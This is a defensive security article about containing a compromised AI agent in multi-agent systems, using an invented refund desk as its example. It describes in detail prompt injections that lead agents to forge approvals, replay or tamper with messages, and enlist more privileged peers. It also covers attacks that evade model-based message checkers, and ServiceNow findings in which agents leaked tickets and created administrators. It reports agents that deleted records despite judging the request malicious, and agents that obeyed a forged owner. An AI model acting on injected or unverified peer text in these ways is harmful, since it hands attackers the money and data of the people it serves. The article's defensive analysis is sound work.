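# Containing a compromised AI agent in a multi-agent system: least privilege, scoped credentials and message authentication

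## Agents, credentials and an example system

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents divide a job and exchange messages. When an attacker gains control of one agent, the others still read its messages, and one of them may have permissions that the compromised agent lacks, such as write access to a database. Containment means designing the system to limit the damage from that first compromise. Most of the methods predate language models, and engineers developed them from the 1970s onward for programs and users that shared one computer.

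Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* (2026), a summary of a report by the network company Cisco, gives an example in which a compromised research agent hides instructions in its output, and a financial agent reads that output and makes unwanted trades. Most organisations in Cisco's report planned to put agents into their business functions, but only 29 percent said they were ready to secure them.

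### Agents, tool calls and credentials

An agent is a language model in a software loop that lets it plan, call tools and react to the results. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same definition. The model can act only through tool calls. It outputs a structured request, usually a function name and arguments. Software outside the model runs the request and returns the result as text, so the model never accesses a database directly.

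*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) represents one turn of the loop as *a* ~ *f*( · | *p*, *Tr*, *M*). The next action *a* is a sample from the model *f*, given the user's prompt *p*, the record *Tr* of earlier actions and their results, and the agent's stored memory *M*. An email that the agent has opened is part of *Tr*, so anyone who can email the agent can add text to the input used to choose its next action.

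A credential is a password, key or token that software presents so that another system will accept its request. The database receives a login and a statement, without the email or the model's reasoning, and checks whether that login may run that statement. An agent can therefore do anything its credentials allow, regardless of its instructions. For example, a system prompt that forbids an agent to delete rows does not remove the delete permission from its login.

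### The refund desk

In this invented example, four agents run the refund desk of an online shop. Intake reads customer email, Research looks up orders, Reviewer approves or refuses each request, and Records writes the outcome to the database. The agents pass work to each other through a shared queue, which is a table in the same database.

| Table | Contents | Rows | Intake may | Records may |
|---|---|---|---|---|
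| customers | names and contact details | 50,000 | nothing | select, insert, update, delete |
| orders | purchases | 400,000 | nothing | select, insert, update, delete |
| refunds | refunds granted | 20,000 | nothing | select, insert, update, delete |
| payout_accounts | where the shop sends refund money | 50,000 | nothing | select, insert, update, delete |
| agent_tasks | the shared queue | 5,000 | select, insert | select, insert, update, delete |

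In SQL, the usual language for databases, select reads rows, insert adds them, update changes them and delete removes them. Only Records writes to the first four tables. Its wide grant is the kind a developer sets up early on to get the system running and then never revisits.

An attacker sends an email that combines an ordinary complaint with text aimed at the model. Once Intake reads it, the attacker controls what Intake writes. Intake inserts a row into agent_tasks, falsely telling Records that Reviewer has approved a new payout account and a refund. Records reads the row and makes both changes, and the shop's money goes to the attacker.

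No step in this sequence violates a database permission. Intake may insert rows into the queue, and Records may write to refunds and payout_accounts. Intake cannot directly alter any of the 525,000 existing rows, but all of them are exposed if Records carries out Intake's requests.

### Why defenders plan for a compromised agent

The text in that email is a prompt injection, which is text placed where a model will read it and written to make the model follow it as an instruction. In a survey covered by Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, links the technique to six of its ten categories of risk for agents. OWASP attributes the root cause to the architecture, because a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any fetched document as one stream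 of tokens and has no reliable way to treat some of them as commands and the rest as data.

Filtering out everything that looks like an instruction would break an agent. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that agents are useful partly because they pick up new instructions as they work. For example, an agent can't use a new tool unless the tool's documentation can change how it behaves. Siu and colleagues define an indirect injection by its context, as a case where the agent follows an instruction from a source with no authority to give it and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. The same words, such as "Delete this file", can therefore be an attack or a legitimate instruction depending on the context.

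*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes the strongest claim about how long this problem will last. In one of its examples, which would also fit the refund desk, someone emails a request for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The agent has to judge whether that statement is true, not spot a disguised instruction. An agent that ignores all such statements will also ignore real approvals.

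The argument compares two cases. In the first, Reviewer has approved the refund and Intake is relaying the approval. In the second, Reviewer has approved nothing, and the attacker has made Intake write the same words. If Records sees the same thing in both cases, any policy it follows must execute the refund with the same probability *p* in both. It therefore carries out the attack with probability *p* and blocks the honest refund with probability 1 − *p*. These two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is a half or more. For example, a policy that executes 90% of honest refunds also executes 90% of the attacker's. A deterministic policy always gets one of the two cases wrong.

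The proof is three lines long and hard to dispute, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that it is conditional. They do not prove that such a pair of states exists in every deployment. That depends on what the agent can verify and what the attacker can control, and additional verification can remove the ambiguity. For example, if Records can look up Reviewer's decision in a place where Intake cannot write, the two states no longer look alike. They argue informally that attackers can keep inventing new contexts, while each check covers only some of them. The "always" in their title rests on this informal argument, which is less of a concern for a refund desk with a handful of actions than for an assistant that may do anything its user might want.

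In their experiments on the unverified case, an attacking model wrote emails to an assistant whose user had asked only for a summary, and tried to make it send a reply. With three parallel runs of up to fifteen attempts each per scenario, the attacker succeeded in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, compared with 0.67% for unoptimised emails. The trick that worked most often was quoting a forged earlier message from the user further down the thread. Two Meta classifiers tested on detecting this kind of email scored 0.43 and 0.59, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

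The setting favoured the attacker, who could read the assistant's system prompt and received feedback after every attempt. The assistant was also instructed not to check with its user before sending. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a much lower figure from a large public competition, in which impersonating an authority or the user worked in 3.4% of about 111,000 attempts. But attackers can try again. If attempts were independent (they aren't quite), twenty of them would give about a 50% chance of at least one success.

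A success rate that is good enough for a spam filter is therefore poor protection for a database. Christodorescu and colleagues note that any security check that relies on a model may refuse correctly 99% of the time, but an attacker will look for the other 1%. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes an official of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that prompt injection "will remain a residual risk" that no product can fully remove. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026), Ariel Fogel, a contributor to OWASP, argues that defenders should go beyond prevention and limit what an injected agent can do.

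Attackers can also compromise an agent without prompt injection, through the software it depends on. Dozens of agent frameworks use LiteLLM to reach their language models. In March 2026, according to Help Net Security, a version of LiteLLM with a backdoor was available on the public Python package index for three hours, and users downloaded it nearly 47,000 times. Training a model to resist hostile emails does not protect against this kind of attack.

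### Least privilege

The oldest way to contain a compromised component is to limit its privileges in advance. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credits David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency with the idea that every program should have the least privilege it needs to do its job. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder, includes it among its design principles, and most later writing on the subject descends from that tutorial. Least privilege reduces what an attacker has after a compromise but does not make a compromise less likely.

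Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs because an agent has no fixed job. The developer of a phone app can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it. Christodorescu and colleagues contrast this with a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs only to open that issue and write in its comment box, with no other access to the user's account. If it is next asked to summarise the issue, it no longer needs permission to write. The right permissions can't be determined until the task is known, and they change with the next task. An agent should therefore have only the permissions its current task needs, and only for as long as the task needs them.

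Records falls far short of this. It always holds permission for four operations on each of five tables, twenty permissions in all, but recording one approved refund requires very few of them.

### The confused deputy

Trimming permissions is not enough, because Records has to keep the permission to write refunds, which is one of the two permissions the attacker wants. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) is the classic account of this problem. Hardy calls it a nearly true story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

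Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the language, and the staff gave it permission to write anywhere in SYSX so that it could save them to a file there. SYSX also held the company's billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

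Hardy rejects the obvious repairs. The compiler cannot block output to every file outside the user's directory, because people have good reasons to send output elsewhere. Blocking the billing file by name would leave the other sensitive files in SYSX exposed, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code that wrote the output was correct when its programmers finished it, and became wrong when someone later gave the compiler the licence.

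He thought the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its licence, and could not specify which one it was using for a given write. He favoured capabilities, which are unforgeable tickets that both identify a file and grant access to it. The user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and a user without a ticket for the billing file could not make the compiler use it as the output file.

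Records is in the compiler's position. A message from Intake supplies the payout account and the refund, as the user supplied the file name, and Records carries out the request with its own login. Gallo (2026), in *Proof-of-Continuity*, reduces the situation to four conditions. Let *U* be the requester, *D* the deputy, and (*o*, *r*) an operation on a resource, here an insert into refunds:

1. (*o*, *r*) is not among the privileges of *U*. Intake cannot insert into refunds.
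2. (*o*, *r*) is among the privileges of *D*. Records can.
3. *U* sends *D* a request. Intake puts its row in the queue.
4. As a consequence of that request, *D* executes (*o*, *r*). Records inserts the refund.

The four conditions alone would also cover legitimate refunds. Reviewer cannot insert into refunds either, so an honest approval that leads Records to write a refund would meet all four. Gallo adds a distinction between what a party may do directly and what it may cause. A customer of a payment service has no access to the bank's systems but is entitled to cause a payment. Similarly, Reviewer is entitled to cause a refund, but Intake is not. The database's permissions cannot express this distinction because they apply to Records, which the database identifies as the source of the write regardless of which agent caused it.

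The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* adapts the older term "confused deputy", calling a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" because it does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. The Record takes this to mean that the traditional fixes do not apply to language models. That is right about the model's own judgment, but Hardy's remedies can still apply to the rest of the system, because they were written for ordinary programs such as the database and any software that checks requests before they reach it.

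### Authentication and authorization

Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary defines "authenticate" as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and "authorize" as granting access. For messages between agents, authentication must also verify that nobody altered the message in transit. Authorization then determines whether the particular request is allowed.

Even if Records could verify that Intake wrote the row about the refund and that nobody had altered it, the refund would still be fraudulent, because the content of Intake's message is false. Proof that Reviewer wrote the approval would help far more, but something must still check that the approval covers this customer, this account and this amount.

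### Three attackers

"Compromised" can mean several things, and a defence that works against one kind of compromise can be useless against another. It helps to define three attackers and assess every defence against each in the same way.

The output attacker controls only what the agent says. The hostile email gives an attacker this control by making Intake write what the attacker wants, while Intake still runs its normal software with its normal permissions. The attacker never sees Intake's password and loses all influence when the shop shuts Intake down.

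The key attacker controls the agent's output and also holds its credentials and its signing key, the secret it uses to mark messages as its own. Poisoned software of the LiteLLM kind can give an attacker these secrets, since code that runs inside the agent's process can usually read them. This attacker can connect to the database as Intake from another computer, and can keep doing so after Intake is shut down, until someone revokes the keys. An output attacker can become a key attacker if the agent can read its own secrets and can be persuaded to repeat them. Christodorescu and colleagues include leaked secrets from Devin, a coding agent, among their eleven case studies of attacks.

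The channel attacker can alter messages in transit or in storage without controlling any agent. At the refund desk, this is anyone who can update rows in agent_tasks. They could wait for a real approval from Reviewer and change its account number. Intake's login does not allow this, because Intake can only read the queue and add to it. If Intake's software signed every message, Records could detect later changes. Signing would not protect against the hostile email, because the software would also sign the false approval that Intake writes.

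## How a compromised agent misuses a peer that can write to the database

An attacker who controls Intake can change the shop's customer, order, refund and payout tables only by getting Records to act on a false message. The attacker can produce such a message in several ways, some of which require more than control over what Intake writes.

### Kinds of false message

Suppose each row of agent_tasks has a task number, a sender, a recipient, a message and a status. The Records agent looks for rows addressed to it whose status is "open", does the work and sets the status to "done". In a legitimate case, Reviewer inserts a row approving a $120 refund on order 7021 to the account the customer already uses.

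An attacker can forge the sender by inserting a row with "Reviewer" in the sender column. The output attacker can do this only if Intake's model fills in that column. If Intake's software always writes "Intake" there, the attacker needs Intake's database login, which the key attacker has. That login is allowed to insert whole rows, so the database will accept any name in the column. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026), a study of attacks on one agent platform, adds that attackers can change role labels, so a message can have its sender's real name but a falsely high rank.

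An agent may accept a forged name with very little supporting evidence. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes a test in which a tester took the display name of an agent's owner, Chris, and opened a new private channel with the agent. The agent had flagged the tester's behaviour as suspicious in an earlier channel, but it had no access to that history in the new one. It accepted the name and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and reassign administrator access. Records has even less history to go on when a request arrives as a row in a queue.

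To alter a genuine message, an attacker needs access to it between sender and recipient. The channel attacker has that access and can change the account number in Reviewer's approval while leaving the sender, order and amount correct. An agent that relays messages can also alter them, without tampering with the channel. If Reviewer's decisions reached Records through Intake, the output attacker could change the account number as Intake passed them on. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), a paper on approvals for agents' actions, includes a similar scripted attack, in which the compromised agent gets approval for one set of arguments and then substitutes another.

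A replayed message is a genuine message that the recipient has already acted on. Intake is allowed to read the queue, so the key attacker can copy Reviewer's approval into a new row, and Records will pay the $120 again. The channel attacker only has to change the old row's status from "done" back to "open". One of the scripted attacks in *Approve What, Exactly?* makes an $80 payment run twice in this way. Signatures do not stop replay, because the replayed message still has a valid signature. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Hop-by-Hop Task Decomposition* (2026) therefore relies on the recipient's own record of the steps it has carried out.

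The easiest attack is to invent an approval, as Intake does after reading the hostile email. Intake writes under its own name and nobody alters the row, so the output attacker needs no other capability. Intake could invent a report in the same way, for example by writing that Research has confirmed a change of bank account. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that chains of delegation need an identity check at every step, because agents in the middle of a chain can claim authority they don't have.

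The attacker can also plant a false entry in data that several agents read, such as a shared store of notes. The entry doesn't have to contain a request. It might only list a different account for a certain customer, and an agent that reads it weeks later may rely on it. At the refund desk, the attacker can use the queue this way, because Intake is allowed to insert rows that the other agents read. Those rows remain after the shop shuts Intake down.

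Without signatures, the three attackers can produce these messages at the refund desk under the following conditions:

| Message | Output attacker | Key attacker | Channel attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged sender | if the model fills in the sender | yes | yes |
| Altered content | only in messages Intake relays | only in messages Intake relays | yes |
| Replay | if the model can submit a complete row | yes | yes |
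| Invented approval or report | yes | yes | yes, by rewriting a genuine message |
| Poisoned shared entry | yes | yes | yes |

The output attacker's column matters most, since someone can become one just by sending an email. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) similarly observes that, in the studies it reviews of attacks that spread from agent to agent, the attacker never needed access to the channels between agents. The compromised agent passed the hostile content on through its normal interface. In one of those studies, an attack that began with a single image given to one agent spread to more than a million others.

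### Why a model accepts a peer's text

Records' job is to act on messages in the queue, so it would do no work if it refused instructions from other agents. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, agents in a hierarchy normally carry out instructions from the orchestrator, the agent that assigns the work, without verifying them independently.

Older models were also less cautious with peers than with people. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, July 2025) tested whether 18 models could be made to install malware. A user's prompt led 17 of them to do so, a retrieved document led 15, and a request from another agent led all 18. These models are now outdated, and newer ones resist blunt requests much better.

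The best recent evidence comes from *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026). Wang and Mannby ran two unmodified commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. Each agent had to answer questions about 180 fictional facts from a store of files. The genuine record was always in the store, but the experimenters had added forgeries that supported the wrong answer. Most forgeries were older than the record they supposedly corrected and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had.

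In one condition, the main model searched the files itself. In another, it had to delegate the search to a weaker sub-agent (Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code, GPT-5.6 Terra in Codex) and answer from the sub-agent's report. The numbers below are wrong answers out of 180.

| Product | Forgery | Main model reads the files | Weaker sub-agent reads them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | note from a senior archivist | 1 | 20 |
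| Claude Code | five forged documents together | 1 | 75 |
| Claude Code | correction notice | 31 | 128 |
| Claude Code | correction notice without the two flaws | 175 | 173 |
| Codex | note from a senior archivist | 0 | 44 |
| Codex | correction notice | 172 | 180 |
| Codex | correction notice without the two flaws | 180 | 180 |

Wang and Mannby conclude that a system is about as safe as its weakest agent. The results for the archivist's note and the set of five documents support this. When the sub-agent was as strong as the main model, errors on these forgeries fell to 0 in Claude Code, and to 1 on the archivist's note in Codex. Delegation may cause errors partly because a weaker sub-agent leaves warnings out of its reports. When Opus 5 opened the forged file itself, it noticed the missing reference line in all 180 trials, but Haiku's reports to Opus 5 mentioned the missing line in only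 96 of 180. Opus 5 then gave the wrong answer in 54 of the 84 trials without the warning and in 21 of the 96 with it.

But the rows without the two flaws matter more for the refund desk, because Intake's false approval also looks exactly like a true one. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe this situation in their argument about indistinguishable states. When nothing in the text revealed the forgery, the strongest models accepted it almost every time, regardless of who read the files, so running Records on a better model would not help.

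Another of their experiments is closer to Records' situation. An attacker misled a worker agent, which reported its conclusion to an aggregator that never saw the source. Five aggregators, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. This is not very surprising, since the aggregators had no other information. When they were also given the source, they repeated the error in 0 of 780 cases. An agent that can look something up is in a much better position than one that has to judge another agent's message by its wording.

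Whether a model believes a false report also depends on how the report arrives. Wang and Mannby delivered byte-for-byte identical false reports by two routes. Models adopted the report in 102 of 120 trials when it arrived as a tool result and in 18 of 39 when it arrived as a message from a peer, though the second sample is small. The difference is relevant to a system like the refund desk, where Records reads its queue by calling a tool, so a message from Intake may look like data from the database.

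Across 18 models, those that best resisted a peer's bare assertion tended to be the most easily misled by a forged document. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 never acted on the assertion but always acted on the document. Explicit instructions hidden in the files failed wherever the experimenters tried them. A present-day attacker would therefore do better to give Records something that looks like an ordinary approval than to give it explicit instructions.

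These were question-answering tasks with two possible answers, and no agent wrote to a database. Measurements of the same fact also disagreed between runs 13% of the time. The attack did not work in a code repository, where the model could check a claim with a single search.

### Experiments with altered messages

Two studies from 2025 tested attacks on the messages between agents. One of them, *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, February 2025), introduced Agent-in-the-Middle, an attack in which the attacker can read and change the messages sent to one victim agent but cannot touch the other agents, their tools or the rest of the traffic. To tamper with the messages, a separate language model reads each one it intercepts, evaluates how well its previous attempt worked, and writes a new instruction suited to the victim's role.

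The experiments used small groups of agents, mostly running GPT-4o, which is now outdated. The agents answered biology and physics questions or wrote short programs. The attacker tried either to make the group refuse the task or to plant something specific in its output: a wrong answer letter, or a function that scanned the names of the user's files. The attack succeeded 40.7% to 99.3% of the time, depending on the task, the attacker's goal and how the agents were connected.

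Groups in which every message passed down a single line of agents were the most vulnerable overall. Attacks aimed at a planted output succeeded against them in 77.4% to 98.5% of cases. Where all the agents could talk to each other, they sometimes noticed and challenged a wrong answer. In one line of three agents, tampering with messages to the second agent changed the answers to biology questions in 43.9% of cases. Tampering with messages to the third, which had no agent after it to object, changed them in 95.3%. The refund desk has both weaknesses, because work moves along a line and Records is at the end of it.

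He and colleagues also attacked two existing programs in which agents play the staff of a software company. Attacks on MetaGPT, whose agents work in sequence with no step for catching errors, succeeded in 75.7% to 100% of cases. Attacks on ChatDev never succeeded when the attacker tampered with messages to its two chief planning roles, but succeeded in 45.4% to 69.3% of cases when the target was the technical chief or the programmer. The researchers attribute the resistance to ChatDev's fixed goal and output for each phase of work, which left less room for an attacker's instructions. This is encouraging for a refund desk, where the permitted outputs are few and easy to specify.

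One countermeasure is to have another model inspect the messages. *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents* (Yan, Zhou and colleagues, August 2025) tested an attack called MAST against such a checker. The attack spreads its changes over several rounds of conversation. In each round, a small model trained for the purpose either chooses a target agent and a goal or leaves the messages alone. Every altered message must stay close to the original in meaning and style.

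The agents and the checker all ran on Llama-3.1-70B, an outdated model. The checker assessed whether each message fitted its sender and the task, and whether it was malicious. MAST succeeded in 71.8% to 95.3% of cases across six tasks and three ways of connecting the agents. Its stealth score, which rises as the checker catches less, was between 67.5 and 82.6. The older Agent-in-the-Middle attack scored between 12.1 and 48.5 on stealth in the same tests, so the checker helped somewhat against cruder tampering.

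The success rates may not carry over to the refund desk. The attacking model chose its own goal for each task, and an attack counted as successful if that goal appeared in the final output. An attacker at the refund desk can't choose an easier goal, because only a particular account number will work. But changing one account number is a smaller edit than most in the experiment, and a checker that judges messages by whether they sound right is unlikely to detect it.

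Neither study gave the agents a database to write to, and He et al. left tools and external databases out of their formal model. Both studies measured the group's final written output.

### Experiments with a compromised agent

*TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, November 2025) tested the output attacker more directly. The benchmark has 300 attack cases in education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Each system has four agents with different jobs, as the refund desk does. To compromise an agent, the researchers added malicious instructions to its system prompt and, in some attacks, gave it harmful tools. They tested ten models, all now outdated, including GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

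A single agent that produced false or disruptive output (a "Byzantine agent" in the benchmark) succeeded in 20% to 70% of cases, depending on the model and how the agents took turns. Two agents that contradicted each other to derail the work succeeded in 4% to 32%. Agents that colluded succeeded in 2% to 16% according to the paper's text, but in 0% to 34% according to its detailed results.

The lower figures mostly reflect failed attempts rather than refusals, which the benchmark counts separately. In the Byzantine cases, refusals never exceeded 8% for any model, and most models never refused. In nearly all the remaining cases, the system went along with the attack but didn't complete it. The rule for collusion also lowers the count, because an attack didn't count as a success if one agent did its harmful part and its partner failed, even though a database owner would still have to deal with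 the part that worked.

In one benchmark episode, an agent received a request to delete all quiz records, identified it as possibly malicious, and deleted them anyway. The agent's assessment was correct, but nothing in the system turned it into a refusal.

The success rates in TAMAS combine harm the compromised agent does with its own tools and harm it causes through its peers, so they are a poor measure of how often a peer such as Records would carry out a bad write. Few studies look at this. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025 and found that about 66% dealt with attacks on what a model reads, such as prompt injection. Only four (4.7%) dealt mainly with the actions that follow, such as misuse of tools. A designer can conclude from the experiments that a peer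 will often accept a false message, but can't get a reliable rate of harmful writes from them.

### Database actions that can follow

Once Records accepts a false message, the damage depends on what its login allows it to do. These actions differ in how soon somebody would notice them and how fully the shop could undo them.

| Action | Example at the refund desk | Visibility | Reversibility |
|---|---|---|---|
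| Insert a false record | a refund that Reviewer never approved | low: one more valid row among 20,000 | the row, easily; the money, perhaps not |
| Change a payout account | the attacker's account replaces a customer's | low: the number of rows stays the same | only with a copy of the old value |
| Delete rows | orders disappear | high for a whole table, low for a single row | from a backup, minus later changes |
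| Change permissions | Intake gains the right to update refunds | low: everything keeps working | easy to revoke, but not what the attacker did with it |
| Change table structure | a column disappears from orders | high: software that uses the column fails | from a backup, with some downtime |
| Copy secret data | customers' contact details appear in agent_tasks | low: the originals do not change | none once the attacker has read them |
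| Leave misleading text | a false note in an order that Research will read | low: the effect comes later and elsewhere | the text, easily; decisions based on it, with difficulty |

The most visible actions are often not the most harmful. A single delete statement without a condition can delete all 400,000 rows in the orders table, but the shop would know within minutes because Research could no longer find any orders. A changed payout account could go unnoticed until a customer complained that a refund had not arrived. The attacker can make the change even harder to detect by having Records restore the old account number after the payment. The table would then look correct, and only a log of past changes would show that the account number had been changed.

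Records also has permission to delete rows from agent_tasks. Intake could therefore send a later false message telling Records to delete the earlier one, which is the best evidence of how the attack began. Investigators would then find that Records made a refund, but no sign that Intake was involved.

Permissions that look reasonable individually can together expose secret data. Intake has no permission on the customers table, but its login can read the queue. When Records reads a customer's details and includes them in a message it writes to the queue, an attacker who holds Intake's login can collect them. Records can leak the details this way without changing the customers table. Deleting the copied rows afterwards keeps later readers from seeing the details, but the attacker still has them.

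Misleading text in a row is the hardest to clean up. Suppose Records adds a note to an order saying that the customer has passed an identity check. A month later, Research reads the note and reports it to Reviewer, which approves a refund based on it. By then the text comes from the shop's own database and has passed through two uncompromised agents. Deleting the note does not correct the decisions that relied on it, and restoring any backup made while the note was in the database would bring it back.

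As described, Records' login cannot change permissions or alter the structure of a table. It could do both if the developer had let Records connect as the owner of the tables, which is a common shortcut. Even without ownership, permission to insert a row can be enough to create an administrator in the many applications that keep their own users and roles in ordinary tables.

### Two findings in ServiceNow's agents

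Several of these actions have occurred in tests of a commercial product. ServiceNow sells a platform that companies use to manage support tickets and other records, and its Now Assist feature adds AI agents. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that he could get a harmless agent on the platform to enlist a more powerful one.

His test used two agents that ServiceNow supplies ready-made. One reads support tickets and summarises them. The other manages records, and can read, create and update them in a large family of tables. Costello also created a user with few rights, who could submit tickets but couldn't read anybody else's. The attack then went as follows:

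1. The user submitted a ticket with an injected instruction in its description.
2. An administrator set the ticket-reading agent to work on that ticket.
3. The agent could not do what the text asked, so the platform looked for another agent that could, and found the record-management agent.
4. The record-management agent read a ticket that the user had no right to see and copied its contents into the user's own ticket.
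5. The user opened that ticket and read them.

The ticket-reading agent corresponds to Intake, and the record-management agent to Records. By default, the agents ran with the rights of whoever had started the conversation, in this case the administrator, rather than those of whoever had written the ticket, which makes this a textbook confused deputy problem. In other tests, Costello got an agent to assign the administrator role to a user he controlled and to email out the contents of records. ServiceNow's own protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

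The attack relied largely on default settings. Agents deployed in the same place automatically joined the same team and could find and call on each other, often without the customer knowing. The attack also depended on tools that ran without human approval. ServiceNow told AppOmni that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation. Its position is understandable, since it advertises agents' ability to find each other, but a customer who added a ticket summariser would hardly expect it to give an attacker a way to reach every ticket.

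The evidence is a demonstration by a researcher in his own test environment. MIT's AI Agent Index, a catalogue of deployed agents, lists it as risk research, not as an incident. His employer, AppOmni, also had a commercial interest, because in November 2025 it announced a product that monitors ServiceNow's agents for such attacks (AppOmni, 2025). But the account describes the configuration and the steps in enough detail for others to check, and ServiceNow did not dispute the behaviour.

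Costello's other report for AppOmni describes how an outsider could impersonate an administrator to ServiceNow's agents. ServiceNow had opened a channel through which outside agents could send messages to its own. Every customer's installation accepted the same secret on this channel and then identified the sender by email address alone, so an outsider who knew the secret and an administrator's address could pass for that administrator without a password. Costello used this to have the record-management agent create a new user and give it the administrator role. The agent could assign the role because it could create records anywhere, and the platform stores role assignments as records.

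AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025, and ServiceNow fixed it a week later and removed the record-management agent from the product. MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), the entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, followed in January. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420*, an entry in another database, lists no known exploitation and classifies the flaw as "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges". The attack began with a forged identity, which got the message accepted, but it relied on the agent's excessive permissions to create a new administrator.

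## Finding and cutting what each agent can do to the database

ServiceNow's record-management agent could create an administrator because it could create records in any table. To find a permission like that before an attacker does, the owner of a system needs a list of what each agent can do and who can send it messages.

### The inventory

The refund desk's database runs on PostgreSQL. In the table below, a pair is one operation on one table, so Records' four operations on each of five tables make 20 pairs.

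| Agent | Tools | Credentials | Database permissions | Pairs | Who can send it text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | read email, use the queue | mailbox password, database login | select, insert on agent_tasks | 2 | anyone with an email address, the other agents |
| Research | look up orders, use the queue | database login | select on orders; select, insert on agent_tasks | 3 | the other agents |
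| Reviewer | use the queue | database login | select, insert on agent_tasks | 2 | the other agents |
| Records | write to the database | database login | select, insert, update, delete on all five tables | 20 | the other agents |

The last column is often longer than planned. The shop's developer meant work to pass from Intake to Research, then to Reviewer and finally to Records. But the queue is an ordinary table, so an agent with permission to insert rows can address them to any other agent.

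The permissions in the inventory should come from the database itself, because setup scripts go out of date. A role, PostgreSQL's term for an account that holds permissions, also has whatever permissions belong to the groups it is a member of and to PUBLIC, which stands for every role. This query tests all 20 pairs for Records and returns those it really has:

```sql
SELECT t, p
FROM unnest(ARRAY['customers','orders','refunds',
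                  'payout_accounts','agent_tasks']) AS t,
     unnest(ARRAY['SELECT','INSERT','UPDATE','DELETE']) AS p
WHERE has_table_privilege('records', t, p);
```

At the start it returns 20 rows. A similar function, has_any_column_privilege, finds permissions that cover only some columns.

Credentials are the easiest part to get wrong. Each entry in the list should state everything the credential allows, not only the use its creator intended. The list also has to cover every credential the agent's software can read, including those in forgotten files.

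### Calculating reach

An agent's reach starts with its own permissions. Add the reach of every peer that acts on its messages unchecked, and repeat this for all the agents until nobody's reach grows. If *P*(*a*) is the set of permissions that agent *a* holds, and *D*(*a*) is the set of peers that act on its messages unchecked, then its reach *R*(*a*) is:

*R*(*a*) = *P*(*a*) ∪ ⋃ *R*(*b*), over every *b* in *D*(*a*)

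"Unchecked" here means that no ordinary software compares the request with a record that the sender cannot alter. Reviewer's judgment doesn't count as a check because Reviewer is a language model. The result is a worst case that covers what an attacker could cause, regardless of how likely it is.

At the refund desk, one round of the calculation is enough. Intake holds 2 pairs itself. Research adds one more, and Records brings the total to 20 because Intake can put a task directly into Records' queue. Research and Reviewer reach 20 in the same way. Every agent can therefore cause any of the four operations to run on any table, although three of them hold only 2 or 3 pairs themselves.

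Longer chains need more rounds. Suppose the shop made each agent accept tasks only from the one before it in the line. In the first round, Intake gains Research's permissions and has 3 pairs. In the second, it gains Reviewer's permissions, which add nothing new. In the third, it gains Records' permissions and has 20 pairs. Stopping after the second round because Intake's total had stopped rising would miss 17 pairs, including every dangerous one. The rule avoids this mistake because Research's total grew from 3 to 20 in the second round, so another round has to follow. With *n* agents, *n* − 1 rounds are always enough.

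The count is crude because it gives the same weight to reading the queue as to deleting every order, so halving the number of pairs doesn't halve the damage. It works better for comparing two designs of the same system and for finding paths nobody had noticed.

Intake has only 2 pairs, so there is little to cut. Its reach shrinks only if something checks its messages or Records can do less. Cutting Records' permissions is simpler because the database can already restrict them.

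### Separate roles without delete or structural rights

The first step is to give each agent its own database role, which the refund desk already does. If all four agents shared one login, Intake would hold all 20 pairs itself, and a key attacker who stole its password could write to the database without deceiving anyone. The database's log would not show which agent had acted, and the shop could not lock out Intake without stopping the other three. Separate roles require some extra administration, since the shop must store and replace four passwords and usually maintain four connection pools.

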